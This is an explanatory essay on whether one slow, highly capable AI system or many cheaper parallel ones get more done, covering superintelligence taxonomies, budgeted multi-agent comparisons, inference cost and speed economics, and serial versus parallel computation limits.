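# One slow, highly intelligent AI or many cheaper ones, and whether intelligence adds up faster than its parts

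## What is being compared, and what "superlinear" means

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of examples to predict text, and most of today's leading AI systems are built on one. It uses computing power at two stages, training and inference. Training sets the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Inference runs the trained model to get answers, which takes computing power again for every question. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and it usually writes them one at a time, each depending on those before it. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, usually with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

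Suppose the same computers can run either one system that is smarter than any person but takes three weeks to answer a question, or 2,000 weaker systems that each take a quarter of an hour. In three weeks, the strong system returns one answer and the weaker ones return about four million in total. The weaker systems have lower latency, which is the time from a request to its finished answer, and higher throughput, which is the total output per unit of time across all requests. But they are the worse choice if none of their answers is right, or if nobody can tell which one is.

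The slow but capable machine is an old idea. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) mentioned in passing that engineers might build a human-equivalent mind on weak hardware if they accepted one that was "literally slow". He thought this far-fetched because he expected hardware to be fast enough long before the software was ready.

The comparison depends largely on whether the work is parallel or serial. Parallel work can be split among workers and done at the same time, such as checking a thousand unrelated invoices. In serial work, each step needs the result of the one before, as in a proof where every lemma rests on the previous one. Adding workers makes checking the invoices faster but does little to speed up the proof.

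### Speed, numbers and quality

The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which distinguishes three forms a superhuman intellect could take. The EA Forum entries *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence* give his definitions. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

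That last definition includes a minimum speed, so a system that thinks better than any human but takes weeks to do what a person does in an afternoon fits none of the three forms.

Simple tasks show how the forms differ. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary and commentary written for a reading group on the book, uses the example of finding one fact on the internet quickly. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Having many people helps more when the job is to read 100,000 documents by morning. A thousand ordinary readers can take a hundred documents each, and a single reader at tenfold speed would need a hundred times as long to finish. To illustrate quality, Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any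 human insight?" A thousand dogs living for one year would be hardly more likely to produce one.

*Superintelligence 5* argues that speed is a greater advantage than numbers. A group needs a task it can split, loses effort to communication, and cannot finish any single piece as quickly as a fast individual can. Groups bring together different knowledge and approaches, but the commentary argues that one fast mind could try different approaches in turn. This argument compares equal multiples (ten times the speed against ten times the people) without considering what each costs.

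Whether speed or numbers can replace quality is a harder question. The argument that enough time can make up for any lack of quality has little practical force. A person with pencil and paper could in principle follow the instructions of any computer program, including a superintelligent one. But if a model needs a trillion operations for each token and the person manages one operation a second, the first token takes about 32,000 years, and the person need not understand any of it. *Superintelligence 5* reports that Bostrom answers the question by separating direct from indirect reach. The three forms are good at different tasks, but each could eventually build the others, so indirectly they can all do the same things.

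*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), is closer to Bostrom's view than to Vinge's. It considers millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, and argues that it is hard to deny that such a population would amount to superintelligence, even though no member exceeds a human. The arguments about the dog and the billion fast humans can both be right if a mind has to pass some threshold before it can use extra time to write down what it has found, build on it and make better tools for thinking. Below that threshold, more time yields only more of the same behaviour. People are clearly above it for many problems, but it is an open question whether other problems are as far beyond a billion fast humans as algebra is beyond a dog.

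### Equal budgets

A thousand systems will often beat one of the same kind, but they may also use a thousand times as much computing. A fixed-budget comparison removes this advantage by giving both sides the same total to spend on computing, including communication. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) contrasts scaling up, which means spending the budget on a single stronger agent, with scaling out, which means spending it on more agents working in parallel. Scaling up can mean using a larger model or letting the same model think for longer.

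Their accounting is simple when every worker reports to one coordinator. If each of N workers thinks for x tokens and sends a report of m tokens, the group costs about

N × (x + 2m)

Each worker's report counts twice toward the token budget because the worker has to write it and the coordinator has to read it. If each worker thinks for 10,000 tokens and sends a 1,000-token report, it adds 12,000 tokens to the total, so a budget of 120,000 tokens allows ten workers. With 5,000-token reports, the same budget allows six. The fair comparison for either group is one agent that may use all 120,000 tokens.

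Tokens are a fair measure of budget only when both sides use the same model, since a token from a large model costs more than one from a small model. Otherwise the budget has to be in money or machine time. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, says the total should ideally include every cost, such as that of the experiments an agent runs while it works (METR 2026).

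### Returns to scale

Let n be the amount of some input, such as workers, tokens or processors, and F(n) the output. The simplest description of how the two relate is a power law:

F(n) = c × n^k

Here c is a constant, and the exponent k determines how output scales with input. If k is above 1, output grows by a larger factor than input, and the returns are superlinear. If k equals 1 they are linear, and if k is below 1 they are sublinear. When the input grows tenfold, output grows about 32-fold at k = 1.5, tenfold at k = 1, and a little over threefold at k = 0.5.

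Ten translators working on separate documents deliver ten times as many pages as one, so k = 1. Averaging is sublinear. If a hundred people estimate the length of a bridge and their errors are independent, the typical error of their average is a tenth of one person's, so a hundred times the input gives ten times the precision, and k is 0.5. The number of pairs a telephone network can connect grows superlinearly. Ten telephones make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, which is 110 times as many, so k is slightly above 2, though people may not use all of those connections.

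Real systems rarely keep the same exponent as budgets grow. Liu and colleagues need theirs to hold only over the range of budgets being compared. METR lists a second common pattern, in which multiplying spending by a given factor adds a fixed number of points to the score. No single k describes that curve, and once the score is well above zero, returns are sublinear and keep falling.

Growth over time can also easily look like superlinear returns. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Even with an exponent of only 0.3, a tenfold increase in input doubles output. Output plotted by year would then grow exponentially, even though each doubling required ten times as much effective compute as the one before.

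### Output needs a unit

This arithmetic is meaningless until F has a unit, and an intelligence test does not provide one. Test designers convert a person's rank among people of the same age into a number centred on 100, so a score of 150 is rarer than a score of 100 but does not mean one and a half times as much of anything. If only the order of the scores matters, cubing every score loses no information. But cubing also changes a system's k from 0.5 to 1.5, which turns sublinear returns into superlinear ones even though the system is the same.

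Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that a better test would help. They define general intelligence as the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that any way of weighting these into one number is arbitrary. A system that scores 3.56 under one weighting will score very differently under another that is about as plausible. They also note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, which nobody takes as proof of human-level general ability. AI benchmarks share part of the problem. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, say researchers often choose a metric because it puts models in the right order, without requiring the distances between scores to mean anything.

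Tasks solved, hours saved, errors avoided and money earned can all be added up, so it makes sense to talk about returns in any of them. But different measures can give different values of k. Even for the people estimating the bridge, k is 0.5 if we measure their typical error and 1 if we measure the squared error, which statisticians use just as often.

A language model can show both superlinear and sublinear returns, depending on what is measured. Fogelson and colleagues count an answer as right only if every token in it is right, and they assume the tokens are independent. The chance of a right answer is then the chance that one token is right, raised to the power of the number of tokens. They also calculate that, on a standard scaling law for training, halving the error takes roughly 90 times the computing. The table applies these two rules to an invented model that writes 100-token answers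 and initially gets about one token in ten wrong.

| Training compute | Wrong tokens | Fully correct answers | Gain in correct answers over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.0045% | |
| 90 | 4.9% | 0.67% | 148-fold |
| 8,100 | 2.5% | 8.2% | 12-fold |
| 729,000 | 1.2% | 29% | 3.5-fold |

Returns are steeply sublinear at every step when measured by the rate of wrong tokens, since 90 times the computing only halves that rate. When measured by the number of fully correct answers, the first step is superlinear, with 148 times as many correct answers for 90 times the computing, but the later steps are not. The result also depends on how much more computing it takes to halve the error. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, put the figure at a million times as much. With that figure, the first step is no longer superlinear, though it becomes superlinear again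 if the answers are three times as long.

The same arithmetic underlies a dispute over "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear suddenly once models pass a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the objection by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) that scores jump when only exact answers get credit, while the same models' prediction error falls along a smooth power law.

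The choice of measure should depend on what the user needs. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes within that interval, so the relevant measure is the success rate, which cannot exceed 100 percent. The other wants the agent to finish longer tasks at a tolerable error rate, and task length has no upper limit. The same improvement can produce different gains on these two measures. If an agent's chance of failure per step falls from 2 to 1 percent, its success rate on ten-step jobs rises from 82 to 90 percent, while the length of job it completes half the time doubles, from about 34 steps to 69.

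METR's note avoids part of the difficulty by fixing a score and comparing the cost of reaching it with each system. The score then only has to rank results, because the difference between systems is measured in cost. The method gives no cost for a system that never reaches the score.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that intelligence adds up faster than its parts may mean any of three things.

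The weakest claim is that two copies do twice the work. This is almost true by definition when the tasks are separate, and it means that the number of tasks completed grows linearly with the number of copies. Genewein and colleagues note that running more instances of one system does not make each instance more intelligent, but they add that a large organisation of such workers might be collectively far more capable.

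A stronger claim is that a group can solve problems that no member could solve alone. Suppose a proof needs one specialist in number theory and one in topology. Neither can produce it alone, but together they can, so output on that problem jumps from zero to one. Genewein and colleagues give the example of research institutes, which take on interdisciplinary problems too hard for any one polymath, but they leave open whether collections of AI agents will improve linearly or superlinearly with size. A single jump doesn't establish a scaling exponent, because two more specialists may add one more proof or none. It also doesn't show whether one mathematician who knew both fields would have cost less.

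The third claim is that a group beats one stronger system of equal cost, which Liu and colleagues call budgeted synergy. It does not require superlinear returns. Suppose a group and a single agent perform equally well at some small budget, and both budgets then grow a hundredfold. If the group's exponent is 0.5 and the single agent's is 0.3, the group's output grows tenfold and the single agent's about fourfold, so the group wins even though both have sublinear returns. If the exponents are instead 1.2 for the group and 1.5 for the single agent, the group loses despite having superlinear returns. Budgeted synergy is also easier to test than superlinearity, because the experimenter only has to find out which side did better, not by how much.

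Results so far depend heavily on what the group is compared with. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) reports that a team of agents and a single agent each succeeded on 73.9 percent of 134 simulated household tasks, even when the team had two to three times the computing. In competitive programming, *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that separate attempts by a model solved more problems than one long agent run at the same cost. Both experiments compare many runs with more work by one agent. The other way to scale up is to use a larger model. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), which matched budgets across several methods, found that a larger model can be both better and cheaper than spending more inference on a small one. A group that beats a single small model may therefore still do worse than a large model run on the same budget.

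## Why a more capable AI may think slowly, and what speed costs

An AI system can take weeks to answer a question for three reasons. The model may be so large that the hardware takes a long time to produce each token. The answer may depend on a very long chain of reasoning, which the model has to write out before it can reply. Or there may be too few chips to meet demand, so requests wait in a queue.

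An AI may take three weeks to answer because its reasoning is long, because it runs slowly, or because the request waits in a queue. Three weeks is about 1.8 million seconds. If the system writes 50 tokens a second throughout, it produces about 90 million tokens, and the delay comes from the length of its reasoning. If it writes one token every two seconds, it produces about 900,000, and the delay comes mostly from slow hardware or the size of the model. At 50 tokens a second, those 900,000 tokens would take only five hours, so if the answer still takes three weeks, the request has spent nearly all of that time waiting. Buying more chips shortens the queue but speeds up a long chain of reasoning much less.

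### Producing one token

To produce a token, a chip multiplies its inputs by the model's parameters, also called weights, and adds up the results. This takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only these active parameters count.

Arithmetic usually takes up little of the time a model needs to write a token. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates the other delays for chips such as Nvidia's H100, which can perform about two quadrillion simple operations a second and read 3.3 terabytes a second from its memory. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, all of them active, each stored as one byte. One token needs 140 billion operations, which take 0.07 milliseconds. But the chip must also read all 70 gigabytes of weights from memory for each token, which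 takes 21 milliseconds, about 300 times as long. The model therefore cannot write more than 47 tokens a second on this chip, however fast the arithmetic is.

Every user's request needs the same weights, so the chip can fetch them once and apply them to many requests, a technique called batching. The table applies Erdil's formula to this model, at his rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The table leaves out the memory each request needs for its own text.

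| Requests in the batch | Time per token | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 ms | 47 | 47 | $11.80 |
| 30 | 21 ms | 47 | 1,400 | $0.39 |
| 300 | 21 ms | 47 | 14,000 | $0.04 |
| 3,000 | 210 ms | 5 | 14,000 | $0.04 |

Processing up to about 300 requests together raises throughput as much as 300-fold without increasing latency. Beyond that point, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the model's weights from memory, so adding requests makes every user wait longer without lowering the cost per request. A provider with more requests does better to send the extra ones to a second machine.

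Batching also affects the choice between one system and many. If a laboratory runs a single chain of reasoning on its own hardware, the chip spends most of its time fetching weights for one user. Under these assumptions, running 300 copies of the model side by side would cost the laboratory no more than running one. A commercial provider avoids this waste by batching requests from different customers, but only if the model has enough of them. If a system is so expensive that few people use it, its small batches may make it even more expensive.

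Real savings are smaller than the formula implies. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests by Zhuang and colleagues on medical language models. Going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost 2.6-fold, whereas ideal batching would have cut it sixfold. The paper's own measurements begin at lighter traffic, where the savings were steepest.

### Why the cheapest setting is not the fastest

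A provider can speed up each token by splitting the model over several chips. With 16 chips, each holds a sixteenth of the weights, and all of them read at once. But each chip then has only part of the result, and the chips must exchange their partial sums before the calculation can go on. Erdil counts four such exchanges in each of the model's layers, the successive stages through which every token passes. A 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers needs 320 exchanges per token, one after another, and each takes longer when more chips take part. For N chips, his simple model gives

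time per token = (reading time on one chip) / N + layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√N − 1)

Splitting the model shrinks the first term and increases the second. For the model above, with 300 requests in the batch, the results are:

| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 ms | 0 ms | 47 | $0.04 |
| 4 | 5.3 ms | 0.6 ms | 168 | $0.04 |
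| 16 | 1.3 ms | 1.9 ms | 308 | $0.10 |
| 64 | 0.3 ms | 4.5 ms | 208 | $0.57 |

The cost per token is proportional to the number of chips, N, multiplied by the time they take. Multiplying the formula by N makes the reading term constant, because 16 chips reading for a sixteenth of the time cost the same as one chip reading for all of it. The exchange term then grows roughly as N to the power 1.5, since the provider pays for every chip while it waits for the others, so any split raises the cost. Splitting the model across four chips makes it 3.5 times as fast for about 12 percent more money, but going from four chips to 16 less than doubles the speed and more than doubles the cost. The model is slower with 64 chips than with 16, and adding more chips of the same kind will not make it faster.

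In this simple model, running at the highest possible speed costs only about three times as much as the bare arithmetic. Erdil calls that unrealistic because it ignores the volume of data that the chips exchange. Larger batches mean more data, so a provider that wants high speed has to use smaller batches, and then fewer users share the cost of reading the weights. In Erdil's fuller model, which includes this effect, a typical provider of Llama 3.1 405B (405 billion parameters) would use 8 chips and deliver 61 tokens a second. The top speed would be 122 tokens a second, using 48 chips. Doubling the speed therefore takes six times as many chips, which makes each token at least three times as expensive, and more if the batch shrinks.

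Erdil notes that without the communication delay, a provider could quadruple the speed each time it doubled the cost per token, with no limit. Faster memory does not remove the delay, and he estimates that doubling the memory's speed cuts the time per token by at most 20 percent when the text is short.

The same model predicts that, when the provider picks the fastest arrangement, time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. Google's PaLM models fit this well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters needed at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. A model a hundred times larger would then be about ten times slower. If today's model writes 100 tokens a second, the larger one would write 10, which is about as fast as people read. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, developers regarded that speed as fast enough a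 few years ago. Size alone is therefore unlikely to turn minutes into weeks, unless the owner has too few chips to split the model well. Otherwise, a delay of weeks requires a long chain of reasoning or a long queue.

Speculative decoding recovers part of the lost speed. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the tokens before the first rejection and replaces the rejected one. The acceptance rule ensures that the output has the same probabilities as if the large model had written everything. If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability 0.8, a draft of five tokens yields about 3.4 tokens per pass. After accounting for drafting, Erdil estimates that the technique doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a fixed cost per token.

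### The extra cost of a long chain

Reading a question is much faster than answering it. All the tokens of the question are available at once, so the chips can process them together, but each token of the answer can be generated only after the one before it. For this reason, Erdil estimates that input should cost about a third as much as output, which is close to the ratio OpenAI charged for GPT-4o in 2024. A system that writes millions of tokens of reasoning does nearly all of its work one token at a time.

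Each token also costs more as the chain grows, because the model stores intermediate results for every earlier token and reads them again for each new one. Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes per token. After 100,000 tokens, it reads 36 gigabytes of stored results to write the next token. Batching can't spread this cost across requests, because each request has its own stored results. With more than about seven such requests in a batch, the chips spend longer reading stored results than reading the model's parameters. At $2 per chip per hour, reading the stored results alone costs about $6 per million tokens.

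The total amount of stored results a model must read grows with the square of the chain's length, because generating each token requires reading the results for all the tokens before it. A chain ten times as long therefore requires about a hundred times as much reading. A different design can reduce this considerably. DeepSeek-V3, another large model, stores only about 60 kilobytes per token, so it has about a sixth as much data to read back over a long chain. A system can also compress its history, though it may lose information it needs later.

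### What providers charge for speed

Providers now sell the same model at several speeds. OpenAI's Fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast as its Standard service, and a November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Fast mode* guide lists the price for GPT-5.6 Sol as twice the Standard rate. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Ultrafast mode generates tokens up to eight times as fast as Standard mode for GPT-6 Astra, a larger model. Ultrafast mode costs six times the Standard rate, or $300 per million output tokens instead of $50.

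Customers who can wait pay less. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives a Standard rate of $40 per million output tokens. Customers who allow two hours for an answer pay $28, and those who allow eight hours pay $24. The Ultrafast service costs $120 until the end of February 2027 and $240 after that, which is ten times the eight-hour rate.

The premium for speed can change quickly. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast for six times the normal price, at $150 per million output tokens instead of $25 (Willison, 2026). By November, Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation listed the newer Opus 5.5 at $40 per million output tokens, also at up to 2.5 times normal speed. These prices depend on competition and on how much capacity a provider wants to set aside for fast service, as well as on the provider's costs.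 Still, customers can now buy a large increase in speed for a similar increase in price.

Some of the fastest services use special hardware. Cerebras makes chips the size of a silicon wafer, each with 44 gigabytes of very fast on-chip memory. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on these chips at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the Standard speed. That implies a Standard speed of about 54 tokens a second.

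Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) attributes the slowness of ordinary chips to limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read the model's weights. Erdil's analysis suggests that, for short texts, communication between chips matters more. He gives the example of Groq's specialised chip, which reads its memory about 24 times as fast as an H100 but delivers tokens only two to three times as fast. A wafer-sized chip may reduce both problems, since parts of the model that would otherwise sit on separate chips can share one wafer. Ordinary chips have also become faster, and the eightfold speed-up for GPT-6 Astra uses Nvidia's standard Blackwell processors.

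When a model generates tokens faster, the whole job speeds up by less. On GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, Cerebras measured a 5.6-fold speedup from start to finish for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model generated tokens 14 times as fast throughout, then other work, such as running tools, took about 12 percent of the original time. Even instant token generation would then make the whole job only about nine times as fast. Anthropic also notes that its Fast mode shortens the time between output tokens more than the wait for the first one.

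The shortage of chips limits who can buy these services. OpenAI offered the Cerebras version only to selected customers and said it would expand access "as capacity grows". Its ordinary Fast mode may move some of a customer's requests back to Standard speed if traffic rises too quickly. OpenAI advises large customers to increase traffic by no more than 50 percent every 15 minutes. A slow model with a huge number of users can therefore have delays caused by limited capacity, separate from the time it needs to think.

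### How long slowness lasts

The cost of a given level of ability has been falling quickly, so a system that is too expensive now may soon be affordable. Estimates of the rate differ partly because they measure different things.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed workload, such as a particular model doing a particular job, falls at least fourfold a year. Each year, better chips give about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, and better inference algorithms reduce the computing needed about threefold. The fall in cost is slower than the tenfold annual growth in effective compute because that figure also includes growing investment, which buys more computing but does not make a single job cheaper. If the fourfold rate holds, a workload that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

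*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracks what customers pay to reach a given benchmark score. A newer, smaller model may match an older one's score, so this measure also includes gains from better training. Genewein and colleagues report the paper's result as a five- to tenfold fall in price per year. They also cite Emberson and Roodman (2026), who found an average fall of 13-fold per year across benchmarks in reasoning, mathematics and science.

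Prices also fall when providers compete harder or accept lower profits, so these figures probably overstate the pace of technical progress. In a discussion of *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, its author agrees that many providers set prices that still allow for low latency, and tries to reduce this problem by using the cheapest provider of each model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but unequally across tasks.

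The price of a token can also be a poor guide to the price of a task. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it cut the Standard price per token by 20 percent. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's results as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The rest of the saving must have come from something else, such as shorter answers or the larger price cut for input that the model has already processed. Conversely, a model that costs half as much per token but writes four times as many tokens costs twice as much per task.

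The cost of any fixed ability falls, but the best available system doesn't necessarily get cheaper, because developers keep adding more expensive abilities. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much recent progress on advanced benchmarks has required more costly models. Toby Ord has argued that inference is a lasting burden because users pay for it with every answer, whereas a developer pays for training once. In reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the cost of a given ability falls so fast that the burden may not last. Both can be right, since a user who wants last year's best system can get it at a low price, while one who always wants the newest may keep paying a high one.

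To estimate how long a system will remain too expensive, let G be the factor by which its cost exceeds what the user can afford, and r the factor by which costs fall each year. The time until it becomes affordable is

years = log G / log r

| Excess cost | Costs fall 4-fold a year | Costs fall 10-fold a year | Costs fall 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.7 years | 1.0 year | 0.9 years |
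| 100 times | 3.3 years | 2.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 years | 3.0 years | 2.7 years |

Each tenfold increase in the gap adds the same amount of time, so the wait grows more slowly than the gap. At these rates, a system that needs 100 times the affordable amount of computing would become affordable in roughly two to three and a half years. This estimate assumes that the trend continues and that the improvements apply to this system. The second assumption may not hold if the system depends on hardware or methods that few others use.

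Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects a related gap to close much sooner. He thinks the period when AI systems can replace top human experts but still cost more than the experts might last three months or less. If such a system starts out ten times too expensive, its price would have to fall tenfold in three months, a rate of 10,000-fold a year. At that rate, even the hundredfold gap would close in six months.

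The estimates differ because the measured rates come from a period when people did most of the work of making AI cheaper, while Greenblatt assumes that the new systems are good enough to speed up that work themselves. To close a tenfold gap in three months, they would have to make costs fall about four times as fast as in the 10-fold or 13-fold estimates, or nearly seven times as fast as in the fourfold one. If progress depends mainly on scarce chips or slow experiments, adding expensive AI researchers may not speed it up much. Estimates of a few years and of a few months are compatible if the longer ones apply before AI systems take over most of this research and the shorter ones apply afterward.

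A cheaper system is also not necessarily faster. Suppose the cost of the three-week answer falls a hundredfold. If the whole saving comes from cheaper chips of the same speed, the answer still takes three weeks. If it comes from a model with a hundredth of the parameters, the square-root rule implies that each token arrives ten times sooner, so the answer takes about two days. If the model instead learns to reach the same answer with a hundredth of the tokens, it finishes in about five hours. Better hardware also reduces latency, but more slowly than it reduces cost. Erdil found that, across three generations of Nvidia chips up to the H100, each new generation raised the speed available at a fixed cost per token by only about 25 percent.

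## Work that can be divided and work that must be done in order

A faster chip shortens every step of a job, but extra workers shorten only the part that they can share. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this point about processors in 1967, and the resulting formula carries his name. If a fraction s of a job is serial and N workers split the rest evenly, Amdahl's law gives

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

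Suppose a job takes one worker ten hours, and one of those hours is serial. A thousand workers can finish the other nine hours of work in about half a minute, but the serial hour still takes an hour. The whole job gets done 9.9 times as fast, and no number of workers can make it more than ten times as fast.

| Serial share | 10 workers | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
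| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call the law a hard upper bound on what parallel work can achieve. The bound is on time, and its effect on cost depends on whether workers are paid while they wait. An employer who keeps all thousand workers on the payroll during the serial hour pays for about a thousand hours of labour to get ten hours of work done. Copies of an AI rented by the token cost nothing while they wait.

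The law also treats the size of the job as fixed. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, pointed out in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If the serial part still takes one hour, a thousand workers with ten hours can do 9,000 hours of shared work in the other nine. That is about 900 times what one worker could do in ten hours. Adding workers therefore helps much more when the job can grow than when the goal is to finish a fixed job sooner.

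### When the slow system finishes first

The total time for serial work is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. A system that takes 20 times as long per step but needs only a fiftieth as many steps finishes in 20/50, or 40%, of the time. For example, if the system that is faster per step needs 10,000 steps of one minute each, it takes about seven days. The slower one needs 200 steps of 20 minutes each, which take less than three days.

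More copies of the quick system help if some of its steps can run in parallel. With a thousand copies, the time depends almost entirely on the serial steps, which must be done in order. If 70 percent of the 10,000 steps are serial, the group needs about 7,000 minutes, compared with the slow system's 4,000. If only 20 percent are serial, the group needs about 2,000 minutes. The group and the slow system take the same time when about 40 percent of the steps are serial, which is the same 20/50 as before.

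Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 one at a time takes 9,999 additions, but someone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 needs only three operations. A more capable system can likewise avoid a great deal of serial work if a problem has a shorter method and the system can find it, though some problems may have no shorter method.

### Problems with no known shortcut

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues give hard Sudoku puzzles as an everyday example of work that must be done in order. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra players speed up only the easy ones, because each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others.

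Rule 110, a simple cellular automaton, is a more formal example. It starts with a row of cells that are each on or off, and eight fixed rules determine each cell in the next row from the three cells above it. Nobody knows a general method for finding row 1,000 without working through the rows in between.

Complexity theory, the study of how the resources a problem needs grow with its size, makes this idea precise. It models a computation as a circuit in which each layer of simple operations must wait for the one before. A problem counts as parallel if circuits of reasonable size can solve it in few layers, meaning at most some fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. For a million inputs the logarithm is about 20, so 20 layers or 400 would qualify. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if no such circuits exist.

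Theorists have proved that some problems, called P-complete, are at least as hard to parallelise as any problem an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. Examples include computing the output of a given circuit of logic gates and predicting the cellular automaton Rule 110. If one P-complete problem had a fast parallel method, so would every problem an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. Most experts think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it, so any claim that a P-complete problem is inherently serial rests on an unproved assumption.

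Even if the assumption holds, parallel methods could still bring large gains. A method that cut a million serial steps to a thousand, the square root of a million, would be very useful in practice. The problem would still count as inherently serial, because the square root of a number grows much faster than any power of its logarithm. The theory also concerns exact answers to the hardest cases. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases that people encounter, or give an approximate answer that is good enough.

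*Complexity no Bar to AI* shows how much theory and practice can differ on hard problems. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is intractable in the worst case, yet by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. That problem is hard because there are so many routes, rather than because the work must be done in order. Still, an approximation may also be good enough for users who want a plan for a physical system or a long project.

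The serial scaling hypothesis is the claim that progress on many important problems in machine learning requires more serial steps, not just more parallel computing. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues apply it to physical simulation, sequences of decisions and mathematical questions. The case is strong for simulation, since colliding billiard balls can in principle carry out any computation. It is weaker for mathematics, where they argue that a school word problem resembles the circuit problem because it is a network of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones. But a typical school problem has only a few steps, and a theorem about how difficulty grows with size has little bearing on problems that small.

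The hypothesis helps explain why capable language models write so much before they answer. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. Widening the network adds work per layer but no more steps in sequence. When the model writes out its reasoning, each new token passes through all the layers again and can build on the tokens before it, so a longer text allows more serial work. Diffusion models also work in many rounds, removing noise to produce an image or a text, but Liu, Preechakul and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, those rounds add only a constant amount of serial computation.

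They also cite experiments by Aggarwal and Welleck in which longer reasoning beat a majority vote over shorter attempts on four mathematics benchmarks when both used the same number of tokens. The result fits the hypothesis but cannot establish it, because voting is a crude way to combine attempts. In competitive programming, separate attempts did better than one long run, as described in the first section.

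### One long chain against many short ones

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove a sharper result about a single task, comparing one long chain of reasoning (a chain of thought) with many short ones. The model receives a randomly ordered list of links between numbered points, which form two separate networks of the same shape. It is also given a starting point and a possible destination in each network, and has to pick the destination that is connected to the starting point. Guessing gives the right answer half the time.

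Their first theorem compares one long chain with a majority vote over many chains of a small fixed length. The long chain can solve the problem for networks of any size, with a length that grows as a fixed power of the number of points. The vote does barely better than a coin toss on large networks, even if the number of chains grows as a fixed power of the number of points. The proof relies on the unproved assumption that circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot solve every problem that a computer can solve with very little working memory. It shows that the number of short chains required grows faster than any fixed power, a weaker result than exponential growth.

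The exponential result comes from a different theorem with a different assumption. Mirtaheri and colleagues treat the model as an explorer who can see only the neighbours of points already visited. The network is a row of junctions, each joined to the next by two paths, one twice as long as the other. The explorer cannot tell from a junction which path is shorter. An explorer with enough steps to take the long path every time will almost certainly arrive. One with somewhat fewer steps than random choices would need on average can arrive only with better-than-average luck across the whole row.

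With about 1,000 junctions and a short path of 10 steps, their formulas give a single run of 22,000 steps at least a 99 percent chance of the right answer. A run of 13,500 steps is right at most 50.06 percent of the time. If every short run has that advantage over guessing, a majority vote needs about 150,000 short runs to be right two times in three. With 2,000 junctions and both step budgets doubled, the vote needs about 500 billion.

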